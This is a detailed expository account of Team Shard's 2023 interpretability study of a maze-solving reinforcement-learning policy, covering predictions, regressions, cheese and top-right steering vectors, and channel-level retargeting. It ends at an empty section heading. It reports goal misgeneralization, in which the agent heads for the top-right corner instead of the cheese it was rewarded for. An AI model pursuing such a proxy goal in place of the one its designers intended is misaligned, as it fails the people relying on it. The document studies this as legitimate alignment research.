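# Team Shard's 2023 study of a maze-solving network and the steering vectors that came from it

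## The maze network and the predictions made in advance, to March 2023

In early 2023 Alex Turner and a handful of collaborators, called Team Shard, studied a neural network that another group had trained to find cheese in computer-generated mazes. They predicted when the network would go for the cheese, found numbers inside it that track the cheese's position, and changed where it went by editing those numbers as it ran, without retraining it. The study is best known for the editing. In May 2023 Turner and others used the same technique on the language model GPT-2-XL, in a post that introduced the term "activation engineering".

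The maze network is a policy network, which takes in what an agent sees and outputs a probability for each action. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm lets the agent act, gives a numerical reward when the agent reaches a desired state, and adjusts the network's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The designers choose the reward but do not directly choose what the trained network ends up pursuing, and the maze network is a small, visible case where the two differ.

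### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in situations unlike its training but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent may also fail in such situations because it no longer acts competently. They describe goal misgeneralization in terms of reward. Training optimizes an intended objective R, but in the new environment the agent earns little of R and behaves as if it were competently optimizing some other reward R′.

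Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent acts "as if" it has a goal by comparing two explanations of the path τ it follows. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward function R. The probability of the path is then p_agt(τ), the sum over candidate reward functions of p(τ | R) times the prior weight of R. The second is that the path comes from a fixed policy with no goal behind it, and p_dev(τ) is the matching sum over such policies. Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. In a small gridworld, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, against 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when it left that route. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so Langosco and colleagues judged their video-game experiments by behaviour.

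In one of those games, CoinRun, the training levels always had a coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Similarly, in the maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and the mouse (the agent's on-screen form) later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere.

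Langosco and colleagues then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Team Shard released in October 2023, describes 15 maze networks, the nth trained only on mazes with cheese on a random free square of the top-right n×n. Larger regions produced agents that found cheese more often in fully random mazes, but Langosco and colleagues noted, with some surprise, that location still served as a proxy until the region was quite large. When Team Shard started, it was therefore already public knowledge that enlarging the region only partly removed the habit of going to the corner. The open question was what a network that partly kept this habit would do in a given maze, and how.

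Team Shard mainly studied the n=5 network, which has 3.5 million parameters and trained on 100,000 mazes over 200 million time steps. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of +10 and ended the episode. The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that uses a second output of the network, an estimate of future reward, to decide which actions to reinforce. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. Researchers can therefore identify a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. By the end of training, the mouse reliably reached the cheese in mazes like those it had trained on.

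### From the image to the arrows

A forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, begins with a 64×64 colour image of the whole maze from above. The image passes through three IMPALA blocks, a convolutional design from 2018. Each block starts with a convolutional layer, which slides the same small filters over every part of its input, and a pooling step, which halves the height and width of the layer's output. Two residual blocks follow. Each runs its input through two more convolutional layers and adds the result to that input, a step called residual addition. Each IMPALA block therefore has five convolutional layers, for a total of fifteen.

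By the second IMPALA block, two rounds of pooling have shrunk the grid from 64×64 to 16×16. The team later looked for traces of the cheese and made its edits at the first residual addition in that block. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations (numbers the network computes during a pass, unlike the weights, which training fixed), for a total of 32,768 activations. Information moves only a short distance per convolutional layer, so each activation here mostly reflects the part of the maze beneath it. Activations match maze squares only loosely, since 16 activations span 25 squares along each side.

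After the third block, a fully connected layer combines activations from the whole grid, and two heads output the policy and the estimate of future reward. The policy head has 15 outputs, although a maze needs only five actions (up, down, left, right, do nothing), because Langosco and colleagues used one architecture for all their games. Two of the directions have three outputs each, the other two have one each, and the remaining seven outputs all mean doing nothing. The team added together the probabilities of outputs that produce the same action.

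The network has no memory. The same image always gives the same probabilities, and so a single picture can hold everything the policy would do in a given maze. Team Shard drew that picture by placing the mouse on every open square in turn, running a forward pass for each, and drawing an arrow with components

x = π(right) − π(left), y = π(up) − π(down),

where π is the probability of the action at that square. A mouse that goes right with probability 0.6, left with 0.1, up with 0.2 and down with 0.1 gets an arrow of (0.5, 0.1), pointing mostly right. The arrows throw some information away: a square with no arrow may be one where the mouse stays put or one where left and right balance. Still, they were a great improvement on watching sample runs, which are noisy because the mouse picks its actions at random from the probabilities. To see what an edit did, the team subtracted the arrows before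 the edit from the arrows after it.

These vector fields were Ulisse Mini's idea. Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the results post of 11 March, that the fields quickly dispelled mistaken ideas about the mouse's behaviour. Mini and Peli Grietzer were Turner's trainees in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. Mini also built the maze editor and much of the code. Grietzer ran the behavioural statistics and found the first channel that tracks the cheese. Turner proposed and supervised the project and came up with the main edits. Two independent researchers helped, Monte MacDiarmid with the code for reading and changing activations and David Udell with the writing. Lisa Thiergart helped organize the project and co-wrote a later post on steering the mouse to the corner.

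### Why a shard theorist would choose this network

The team took its name from shard theory, a view that Turner developed with Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University. A shard is, roughly, a piece of learned computation that grew out of similar rewarded events in the past and pushes behaviour in some direction when certain contexts switch it on. Introducing a podcast interview with Pope, Filan (2023) contrasted ruthless, coherent optimization with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires", which is what shard theorists expect.

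One reader of the March results could not see what they had to do with shard theory, beyond the team's name. Turner's reply, in the comments under Turner and colleagues, lists what the theory claims:

- Agents will have several goals, each active in certain contexts, and treating them as optimizers of one fixed objective is less useful.
- One can predict which goal will be active by asking which past rewards the present situation resembles, for instance whether the cheese is near the top-right corner.
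- Each goal consists of smaller circuits ("subshards") that one can manipulate separately.
- One can predict what goals an agent will form from the schedule of rewards in training.

The n=5 network suits these claims better than the n=1 network does. When the cheese is always on the corner square, a network can get full reward by learning only to go to the corner, which is a single goal, though the wrong one. When the cheese is somewhere in a 5×5 corner region, the mouse gets no reward just for reaching the region. It also has to find the cheese, which this mouse reliably did, so a corner goal alone cannot explain its success in training. A cheese goal alone could explain that success, but it would also have sent the mouse to the cheese in test mazes, where the mouse often went to the corner instead.

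A longer comment under the same post goes further, using this as evidence against the idea that training selects first for reward and the network's built-in biases only break ties. If that were true, the 5×5 setting should have produced a network that only sought cheese. Another commenter doubted that anyone holds such a strong form of the idea, since it would also imply that training nearly always produces networks that memorize their training data. That objection seems right, and it limits how much the argument refutes.

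The reward argument does not rule out a rival account, in which the network's policy is "go to the top-right region, then to the cheese". That policy would collect the reward in every training maze, and it could fairly be described as a single two-step plan. The evidence against it is the mouse's behavior at decision squares, where it turns toward cheese well outside the region in some mazes but not in others.

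Turner had made an informal forecast from shard theory beforehand, in a comment under *Unpacking shard theory as hunch, question, theory and insight*, an outsider's attempt to pin the theory down. The forecast was that an agent trained on mazes with a red exit somewhere in the right half might acquire one component that favours going right and another that favours going to red things, each working competently in its own context. The n=5 network is close to this example, with cheese in place of the exit. But Turner conceded in the same comment that the theory was not yet at the stage of "precise predictions" and that calling it a theory may have been a mistake. The outsider thought the research so far was building a language in which someone might later state a falsifiable theory. A success for the forecast above would therefore support the general picture more than any worked-out mechanism.

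### The questionnaire

Less than two weeks before the results came out, Turner, whose forum name is TurnTrout, invited readers to make their own predictions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. The post described the network and its training and asked for probabilities on about two dozen propositions. Turner explained that team members had been writing down individual predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight bias, and he committed to publishing the results whether or not they were impressive. The first phase of experiments was already over, but readers had seen neither the results nor the team's forecasts, which stayed private.

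One question asked respondents to divide 100% between three descriptions of the network: it has a single objective that it plans towards, several contextually activated goals, or "something else weirder". Another asked whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of chosen squares by hand-editing a small share of the activations. Five people who answered both questions under TurnTrout's post gave these figures.

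| Respondent | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder | Can redirect by editing at most 0.1% of activations | Cannot redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who had talked with the team about its results | 10% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 75% |
| B | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% | 60% | 7% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% | 62% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| E, who may have answered after the results | 80% | 15% | 5% | 10% | no answer |

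Only D favoured the answer that shard theory suggests. The three who preferred "weirder" did so partly because they distrusted neat explanations in general; A wrote that models are "kinda cursed" and that clean structure is a bad bet. B refused to put a number on "several contextual goals", which is a fair objection to the question. The team did conclude that the network has several context-dependent goals, but it also warned in the March post that those goals are richer than "get the cheese" plus "go to the corner", so a respondent who had bet on "weirder" could claim to be partly right.

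Predictions about redirection varied widely, partly because of the question's wording. The final version of the question required success in at least 75% of random mazes, which A thought was far too high. B and C answered a version without that requirement. A also pointed out that the percentages are ambiguous because they depend on what counts as an activation. Within the studied layer alone, 0.1% is about 33 numbers, and the strictest option, 0.01%, is about three.

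The forecasts about behaviour were more alike. Most respondents expected the mouse to go to the top right unless the cheese was near, but they disagreed about what "near" means. A guessed a cut-off of around five squares, measured in a straight line rather than along the corridors. C was asked which factors would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese, with other factors held constant. C put 90% on the cheese being closer to the top-right square in a straight line, 70% on the cheese being closer to the decision square in a straight line, and only 35% on the decision square being closer to the corner. A sixth respondent expected the mouse to take the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes, and in very large ones to follow the two-step plan mentioned earlier, going to the corner region first and then looking for the cheese there.

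Before the project began, Turner proposed a single behavioural experiment, which was to check whether straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's choice after controlling for the number of steps. Reward that shrinks with delay makes the number of steps relevant to a policy, but not closeness through a wall. If the sight of nearby cheese activates a cheese-seeking shard, however, closeness through a wall should matter. This is the clearest case of a prediction that the team drew from shard theory in advance, though A's answer shows that one could arrive at it without the theory, or with a hint, since A had talked with the team.

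One commenter asked whether the team had also written down conditional predictions, stating what they would expect if a given assumption held and what they would expect if it failed. Without such predictions, a researcher who turns out wrong can keep a favourite assumption and blame something else. The questionnaire is not structured this way. Turner and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem in their own work. They had expected a corner goal and a cheese goal, and for some time they dismissed mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. They also admit that Turner did not record a prediction before making one of the main discoveries, that moving a few activations changes where the mouse goes.

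In the questionnaire and again in the March post, the team promised a retrospective with its own answers, but this does not seem to have appeared. The team's collected series, *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023), has four entries: the questionnaire, the March results, a post on steering the mouse to the top right and one on behavioural statistics. The sixth respondent asked for the figures that would settle two of their forecasts, and Turner gave a rough estimate for one. Turner also said that the team had not answered every question on its list and had included some so that readers could not guess what it had found.

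## Predicting and changing the agent's choice, March and April 2023

Turner's only proposal before the project was to test whether straight-line distance to the cheese matters after controlling for path length. This test became part of a wider attempt to predict the mouse's choice at decision squares. For the March results post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes. It reached the cheese in 69.1% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often.

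### What predicts the choice

To improve on that guess, the team used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a maze and turns the total into a probability:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

A negative coefficient b means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when the feature x is larger. Nearly all the candidate features were distances between landmarks (the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the 5×5 corner region), measured both in a straight line and in steps along the corridors. The fitting procedure penalized large coefficients, which pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features towards zero. Grietzer removed features one at a time and kept the four whose removal reduced accuracy. With those four, a model fitted on 8,000 mazes predicted the outcome in the other 2,000 with 83.3% accuracy.

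One of the four coefficients had an unexpected sign. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner region. The team had expected a greater distance to weaken cheese-seeking, because such mazes would look less like the training mazes. One commenter found the sign natural, since a long walk to the corner should make the corner less attractive. Another, Dan Braun, warned that correlated features have unreliable coefficients, and that even the signs can be misleading. This is a serious problem here because cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line.

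In April, Peli Grietzer redid the analysis with Turner's help in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023). Of 10,000 runs, 5,239 were in mazes with a decision square, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. Grietzer first tested eleven features one at a time. Six predicted the outcome more accurately than the 71.4% baseline, and the best reached 77.5%, but none of the distances between the decision square and the corner beat the baseline. Grietzer then put the six into one regression and repeated it over 2,000 random splits of the data. Only three kept the sign they had when used alone, and together these three reached 82.4% accuracy. The feature with the unexpected sign had not beaten the baseline on its own, which supports the team's original suspicion that it was a statistical artefact.

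| Feature | March coefficient | April coefficient | April accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right square | −2.786 | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | −1.084 | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | −0.623 | −0.516 | 81.7% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to corner region | +1.326 | not used | – |

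The coefficients make sense if the team rescaled the features, probably to standard deviations. They cannot be per maze square, because the mouse would then almost never reach cheese ten squares from the corner. If the units are standard deviations, and with the April intercept of 1.355, the mouse has a predicted chance of about 80% of reaching the cheese in a maze that is average on all three features. Increasing any one feature by one standard deviation lowers this chance to 49% for the cheese's distance from the corner, 69% for the number of steps to the cheese, and 70% for the straight-line distance to the cheese. Grietzer cautioned against relying on the sizes of the coefficients and put more weight on their signs, which were stable.

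The distance from cheese to corner is the best supported of the three. Removing it lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and the effect also appears in individual mazes. In one March example, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another maze it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner. The evidence for the number of steps comes mainly from edited mazes. When the team lengthened the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese.

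### The weak evidence for straight-line distance

A simple reward-seeking agent would ignore the straight-line distance that Turner had singled out. Suppose it values the cheese at V_c and the corner at V_k, and discounts both by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it must take. At the decision square it would compare

γ^(steps to cheese) · V_c with γ^(steps to corner) · V_k.

Straight-line distance does not appear in either expression, so if it affects the mouse's choice, the mouse is not an agent of this kind.

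The regression gives this effect little support. Removing straight-line distance lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, slightly more than removing the number of steps does, but the two distances have a correlation of 0.886, so either can largely replace the other in the regression. Maze edits that change only the straight-line distance are hard to make, and Grietzer described the team's experience with them as mixed and limited. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing straight-line distance did not lower accuracy, although the other main patterns held up. Grietzer called the evidence weak, and according to a footnote, Turner would no longer have made the effect a headline result.

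The October paper, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, makes a stronger claim. Its main text says the effect indicates that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it. An appendix is more cautious about this feature than about the number of steps, but also says that the conclusions held on another 10,000 mazes, without mentioning that the feature had made no difference there.

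The paper also compares this network with the other maze networks, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for steps and for cheese-to-corner distance are negative in all thirteen networks, from n=3 to n=15. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese is zero in three networks, within 0.05 of zero in two more, and positive in one. It is most strongly negative, at −0.745, in the n=5 network that the team had chosen to study. The paper describes these results as mostly consistent across networks, which is fair for the first two features but overstates the consistency of the third.

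### Several goals or one utility function

Much of the case for shard theory depends on this weak result, because a fairly simple utility function could produce the two strong ones. Grietzer offered a candidate. The agent gets some value on every turn, more when it is closer to the corner, and a fixed bonus for standing on the cheese. It discounts the future and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. One way to write what it maximizes is

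Σₜ γᵗ · [1 / (distance to corner at time t) + B · (1 if on the cheese, otherwise 0)].

Such an agent loses little by visiting cheese near the corner, and discounting makes cheese many steps away less attractive. Grietzer doubted that a function of this kind would match the mouse's behaviour in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test.

He preferred to describe the mouse in terms of shards for two reasons. The mouse's priorities may change as it moves through a maze, which a fixed utility function would not allow. Even if they do not change, the function that fits may combine distances so oddly that "several tendencies, each stronger in situations like those that earned reward" is the shorter description. The regressions cannot settle whether the priorities change, because they use only one choice per maze, but the vector fields can help because they cover every square. In one maze from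 the March post, a mouse placed just three squares north of the cheese heads for the corner. Neither side thinks that a utility function fits the mouse perfectly, and they disagree about which approximation predicts best.

A commenter under Grietzer's post objected that the network was too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents. With a larger network, another architecture and enough training, an agent might learn an explicit path-finding algorithm, and "it seeks the cheese" would then be a simpler and more accurate description. Turner replied that search is awkward to represent in a convolutional network, but that this network was not weak at its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, as did a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer. Mini had retrained networks of the same design and found similar behaviour. Turner added that an agent made of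 shards can still choose actions for their expected consequences, without running a search for one fixed objective in every situation. This answers the objection that shard theory cannot describe capable agents, but it also leaves fewer observations that could count against the theory.

The commenter then proposed a test in which DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment as well as a policy, would be trained on the same mazes. The commenter gave even odds that it would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%. Turner, who had read little more than a few figures of the DreamerV3 paper, said he would be somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. He expected the cheese vector described below to work on the DreamerV3 policy too if that policy were a similar convolutional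 network. He also thought that neither result would do much to support or undermine shard theory as applied to language models. No one in the exchange reported results from the test.

The commenter also argued that modest changes to the training mazes would remove the behaviour, and that letting the cheese appear at 25 random squares all over the maze would make the agent a pure cheese-finder. Turner agreed that this might bring it closer to one, but doubted that many other slight changes would, since even the n=15 agent sometimes went to the corner. The commenter predicted that the n=15 agent would reach the cheese more than 95% of the time. Turner replied "Nice prediction!" and pointed to the reward curve in Langosco and colleagues. Both views are compatible with an agent that keeps the habit of going to the corner but rarely shows it. Training with cheese everywhere is a poor test of the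 theories, because both predict an agent that finds cheese everywhere.

Training with cheese in both the top-right and bottom-right corners, another of the commenter's suggestions, would be more informative. The commenter expected the agent to reach the cheese in well over 69% of test mazes. For the remaining mazes, Turner leaned towards expecting the agent to have a general tendency to go right, ending either high or low, but said he did not know whether it would instead learn a separate goal for each corner.

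### Subtracting the cheese

Regressions can only show what the mouse's choices go along with. To change a choice, the team edited the network's activations as it ran. The first edit they tried, Turner's idea, was a steering vector, a set of activation differences between two forward passes. Write A(m, c, s) for the 32,768 activations at the studied layer in maze m, with the cheese at c and the mouse at s. Let s₀ be the starting square and ∅ mean that there is no cheese. The cheese vector is

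v = A(m, c, s₀) − A(m, ∅, s₀),

and on each later pass the team replaced the activations with

A′(m, c, s) = A(m, c, s) + αv,

where α = −1 subtracts the vector and α = +1 adds it. The March post illustrates this with a made-up network that has only two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). If the mouse then reaches a square where the activations would be (0, 0), subtraction makes them (−1, −1), and the rest of the pass continues from there.

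At the starting square, the subtraction is the same as deleting the cheese from the picture, since A(m, c, s₀) − v = A(m, ∅, s₀). But the team computed v once per maze, at the starting square, and then used it wherever the mouse went. At another square the result is

A(m, c, s) − A(m, c, s₀) + A(m, ∅, s₀),

which equals the cheese-free activations A(m, ∅, s) only if the cheese adds the same amounts to the layer wherever the mouse stands. The algebra does not guarantee this. Still, activations at this layer are mostly local, so one would expect it to be roughly true when the mouse is far from the cheese.

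One commenter similarly argued that subtracting the cheese from the input pixels would erase it, and that the same should hold at later layers for as long as the network is still decoding the image. The layer where the subtraction stops working would then mark where planning begins. Turner had tried the subtraction at every available layer and chose the one used for the results below because the effect there looked interesting.

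In 100 mazes, each with its own cheese vector, the team compared the policy's probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square before and after subtracting that vector. The median probability fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the largest increase in any maze was 0.005. The probability of heading for the top right rose substantially, while other actions, such as turning back, hardly changed. As a control, the team added random numbers of similar size to the activations, and the policy became somewhat incoherent. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would turn the mouse away from the cheese and leave its route-finding intact.

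The team first thought that v measured a general motivation to get cheese. If so, adding v should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it had almost no effect. Grietzer proposed instead that subtracting v stops the network from detecting cheese at one place in the image. On this account, a stronger signal makes no difference because the network already detects the cheese there. A cheese vector should then work in another maze only if the cheese is in about the same place, and the team's results matched this prediction. The vector from maze 0 had no effect in maze 3 but worked in maze 795, where the cheese is in the same position as in maze 0. Vectors often worked when the cheese was up to two squares away in each direction.

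Blindness to cheese only partly explains the effect of subtracting the vector. In mazes 0 and 12, subtracting it gave practically the same vector field as removing the cheese, but in maze 7 it did not. Maze 7 is only 5×5, and the assumption of a constant contribution may fail when the mouse is never far from the cheese. The October paper still calls blindness to a location an important approximation to what the vector does. On that interpretation, the edit changes what the network detects more than how much it values cheese, so "subtracting a goal" is a misleading description.

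### Adding the corner

If such edits work in general, one teammate objected, the team should be able to find more than one of them in the maze network. Turner had failed to find a second in January. He now gave himself a day, and Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, reported that the first idea he tried had worked, after he had given it a 30% chance. It built on Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more drawn to the top right when the topmost reachable square on that side is closer to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner opened a path to the extreme corner, ran a forward pass on that maze and another on the original, with the mouse at the start and the cheese unchanged, and subtracted the original's activations. An isolated open square in the corner was not enough, since the mouse had to be able to reach it. (The formula in the October paper's main text has the subtraction the other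 way round, but its appendix agrees with Turner's post.)

In maze 0, the unedited mouse settles well short of the top-right corner. Adding the top-right vector makes it go all the way there. Adding half the vector has a minor effect, and adding five times the vector has little more effect than adding it once. The mouse still behaves roughly reasonably at ten times the vector, but at twenty times it favours going down and left almost everywhere. The vector usually has less effect in small mazes. In the October paper's test over 100 mazes, adding the vector raised the probability of turning towards the corner at the decision square.

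The top-right vector often works in other mazes, though not always as intended. The vector from maze 0 sent the mouse to the corner in maze 2, but in maze 28 its effect was closer to "go up, then right". A vector from a very small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a large one, probably because small mazes sit in the middle of the image, surrounded by walls, so the top right of a small maze is near the middle of a large one. If so, the vector represents a location in the image, much like the cheese vector. The October paper suggests instead that the vector raises the priority of going to the corner, which does not easily explain why the mouse went to the middle of the large maze.

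Turner also added the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector, and the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme corner. He could not explain why the two edits did not interfere, or why the network still worked when it had never been trained with such additions. The October paper says only that the vectors "sometimes" combine this way. These two are also easy to combine, because both edits favour the same turn at a decision square.

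Turner tried the cheese vector on the other fourteen networks to check that the n=5 network was not a lucky choice. He had avoided looking at their results beforehand and had recorded an 80% probability that subtracting the vector would visibly work on at least seven. It worked on all those that ever went out of their way for cheese. The n=1 network never does, the n=2 network does so too rarely for a clear verdict, and the n=14 result was less clean than the others. Turner judged success by looking at vector fields. The networks were trained on different mazes but share one architecture, so the check does not show whether the method works on other architectures.

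Adding the cheese vector to the n=5 network does almost nothing, and neither does subtracting the top-right vector. Turner could not explain either result. Grietzer's account of the cheese vector might extend to the top-right vector, since the original maze has no path to the extreme top-right corner, so subtracting the signal for one would remove something that is not there. But the n=6 network does not fit easily with Grietzer's account. In maze 0, adding the cheese vector made that network seek the cheese more, even though subtracting the vector affected it in nearly the same way as the n=5 network.

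## The channels that track the cheese, March 2023 to 2026

A cheese vector has 32,768 entries, and subtracting them all at once shows little about which ones matter, so Peli Grietzer looked through the channels it affected one at a time. Turner had built a display that redrew the activations after every change in Mini's maze editor. In channel 55, Grietzer saw positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere, and the positive numbers moved when the cheese did.

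Grietzer then set the whole channel to zero and checked the vector fields of dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, and he noticed no other change in its behaviour. Other channels carrying the same information would explain why the effect was slight. The team inspected the layer's 128 channels by eye and picked out ten more whose positive activations track the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They set no numerical cut-off, so the total of eleven depends on their judgement.

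### Steering the mouse with one activation

Turner suspected that moving the positive numbers in channel 55 would move the mouse. The team called this kind of edit retargeting, and its simplest version has four steps:

1. Choose a target square and find the matching position on the channel's 16×16 grid by scaling the coordinates.
2. Run the forward pass as far as the studied layer.
3. Set the activation at that position in channel 55 to +5.5, leaving the other 32,767 activations alone.
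4. Finish the forward pass and use the resulting action probabilities. Repeat the edit each time the mouse moves.

The mouse often heads for the target and ignores the real cheese, which is still in the picture. The team tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on maze 0, where the edit worked reliably in the top half and less well in the bottom half. In the comments under the March post, Turner roughly estimated that editing about eleven activations would send the mouse towards the top left 50% of the time and towards the bottom right about 14% of the time. Eleven activations are well within the questionnaire's 0.1% limit, but both estimated success rates are well below the required 75%.

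For the October paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team replaced such estimates with a measurement. The normalized path probability of a square is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to it:

P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · πₙ)^(1/n),

where n is the number of steps and πᵢ is the probability that the policy takes the right action at step i. Suppose a path has three steps, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The chance of walking straight to the target is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the normalized path probability is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Taking the root allows a fair comparison between near and distant squares, since the plain product shrinks with every extra step.

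The measure can stay high even when the mouse usually takes a wrong turn. If a mouse takes the right action with probability 0.99 at nine squares and 0.05 at the one fork on its route, it will walk straight to the target less than 5% of the time, but the normalized path probability is still 0.73.

The team removed the cheese from each maze, targeted every open square in turn and averaged the results. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695. Using a larger value in a single channel did not make up the difference. If each step of a 20-step path had the average probability, a direct walk would be about four times as likely with all eleven channels edited as with channel 55 alone, although both chances would be below 0.1%. These figures understate how often the mouse arrives, because it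 can waste a few moves and still get there.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The team concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they had not found. This is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it. Real cheese changes a whole patch of activations in each of the eleven channels, by different amounts. The edit changes only one activation per channel, by a fixed rule, so some of the gap may come from how crudely it imitates the cheese.

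Control also weakens as the target gets farther from the path between the starting square and the top-right corner. The unedited mouse rarely visits such squares either, so the team divided the probability of reaching the target after the edit by the probability before it. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped everywhere, but often not enough to get the mouse to the target. Real cheese also attracts the mouse less when it is far from the corner, so this limit is to be expected if the network treats the edited activation much as it treats cheese. The October measurements also showed that larger mazes are harder to steer in, although in March the team had the impression from a single large maze that they might be easier.

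### Do the channels carry anything else?

If the eleven channels affect behaviour only by passing on the cheese's location, the walls of the maze should not change what they contribute. The team tested this by resampling, which meant running a forward pass on a second maze and using its activations for the eleven channels in place of those from the original maze. The mouse's behaviour should stay the same if the cheese is in the same place in both mazes; otherwise, the mouse should act as if the cheese were at its location in the second maze.

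The first results were in the right direction but weak. Over 30 mazes, the average change in action probabilities was as follows.

| Channels replaced | Second maze has cheese in the same place | Second maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese matters for the cheese-tracking channels and not for the others, as predicted. But the 0.88% figure should have been close to zero, and it is higher than both figures for the control channels, about which the team had made no claim. Turner acknowledged that the numbers were somewhat weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true.

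The team suggested that the channels they had picked had an unusually large influence on behaviour, so any disturbance to them would show up more. Results for two single channels fit this explanation. Resampling channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% otherwise, while resampling channel 52, a randomly chosen control, changed them by 0.06% in both cases. The team also distrusted the average, because many tiny changes in corridors can produce the same figure as a few large ones at squares where the mouse has a real choice.

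The October paper adds a test that avoids the second problem. In 200 mazes, the team checked whether resampling changed the mouse's most likely action at the decision square. It did in 11% of mazes when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere. This is much better evidence for the hypothesis. Cheese in a new place often gives the mouse no reason to turn differently, so the other 60% are not necessarily failures. The team accepted that the 11% shows the channels carry, or at least disturb, something besides the cheese's location.

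The negative values in channel 55 seem to matter little. The next residual block begins with a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so they cannot affect the computation inside that block. They can still bypass the block through the residual addition. To test whether this route mattered, the team overwrote the whole channel, smoothing out the negative values around one positive spot. Retargeting worked about as well as before.

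### A location or a motivation?

Team Shard described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter under the March post asked why they did not call it the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should most directly change the agent's picture of the maze. Its motivation could stay the same, just as a person who goes to the wrong shop because someone changed the address in their phone still wants the same things.

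Grietzer replied that several channels encode the cheese's location, and that each seems to start a computation that encourages cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. He called each channel a "perceptual gate" to one of these computations. Channel 42 is the best evidence for this. Editing it had a very different effect from editing channel 55, and that effect was apparently limited to certain parts of the maze. Mini also found signs that the later layers use the two channels differently. Channel 88, another of Grietzer's examples, is weaker evidence, since editing it had nearly the same effect as editing channel 55.

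Turner answered that by "motivation" he meant the whole chain of computation that draws the agent to a place in the maze, where that place depends on where the cheese is, if there is any. By this definition, an edit that changes where the agent "thinks" the cheese is also changes part of its motivation. He added that any motivation must eventually break down into steps that do not look motivational on their own, and that people should expect this to feel odd at first.

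The commenter agreed but argued that editing beliefs would not give reliable control over a more capable agent. When an agent makes complicated plans, no simple rule connects a change in its beliefs to a kind of behaviour such as "put the red balls in the blue basket". If some part of an agent did allow that control, the commenter would call it the agent's values. Turner agreed. He did not think it practical to control artificial general intelligence by redirecting its internal search, and said that scalable control of this kind was not his main interest. He wanted to understand how training builds motivations, so that people could design training better, and to find new techniques for interpreting and steering AI.

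This was a substantial concession, because the post had presented a "motivational API" for retargeting the agent. The commenter's description also fits the retargeting results well. The mouse sometimes ignores an edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. This suggests that the edit changes where the cheese seems to be, and that something later in the network determines whether the mouse goes there.

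### Where the network decides

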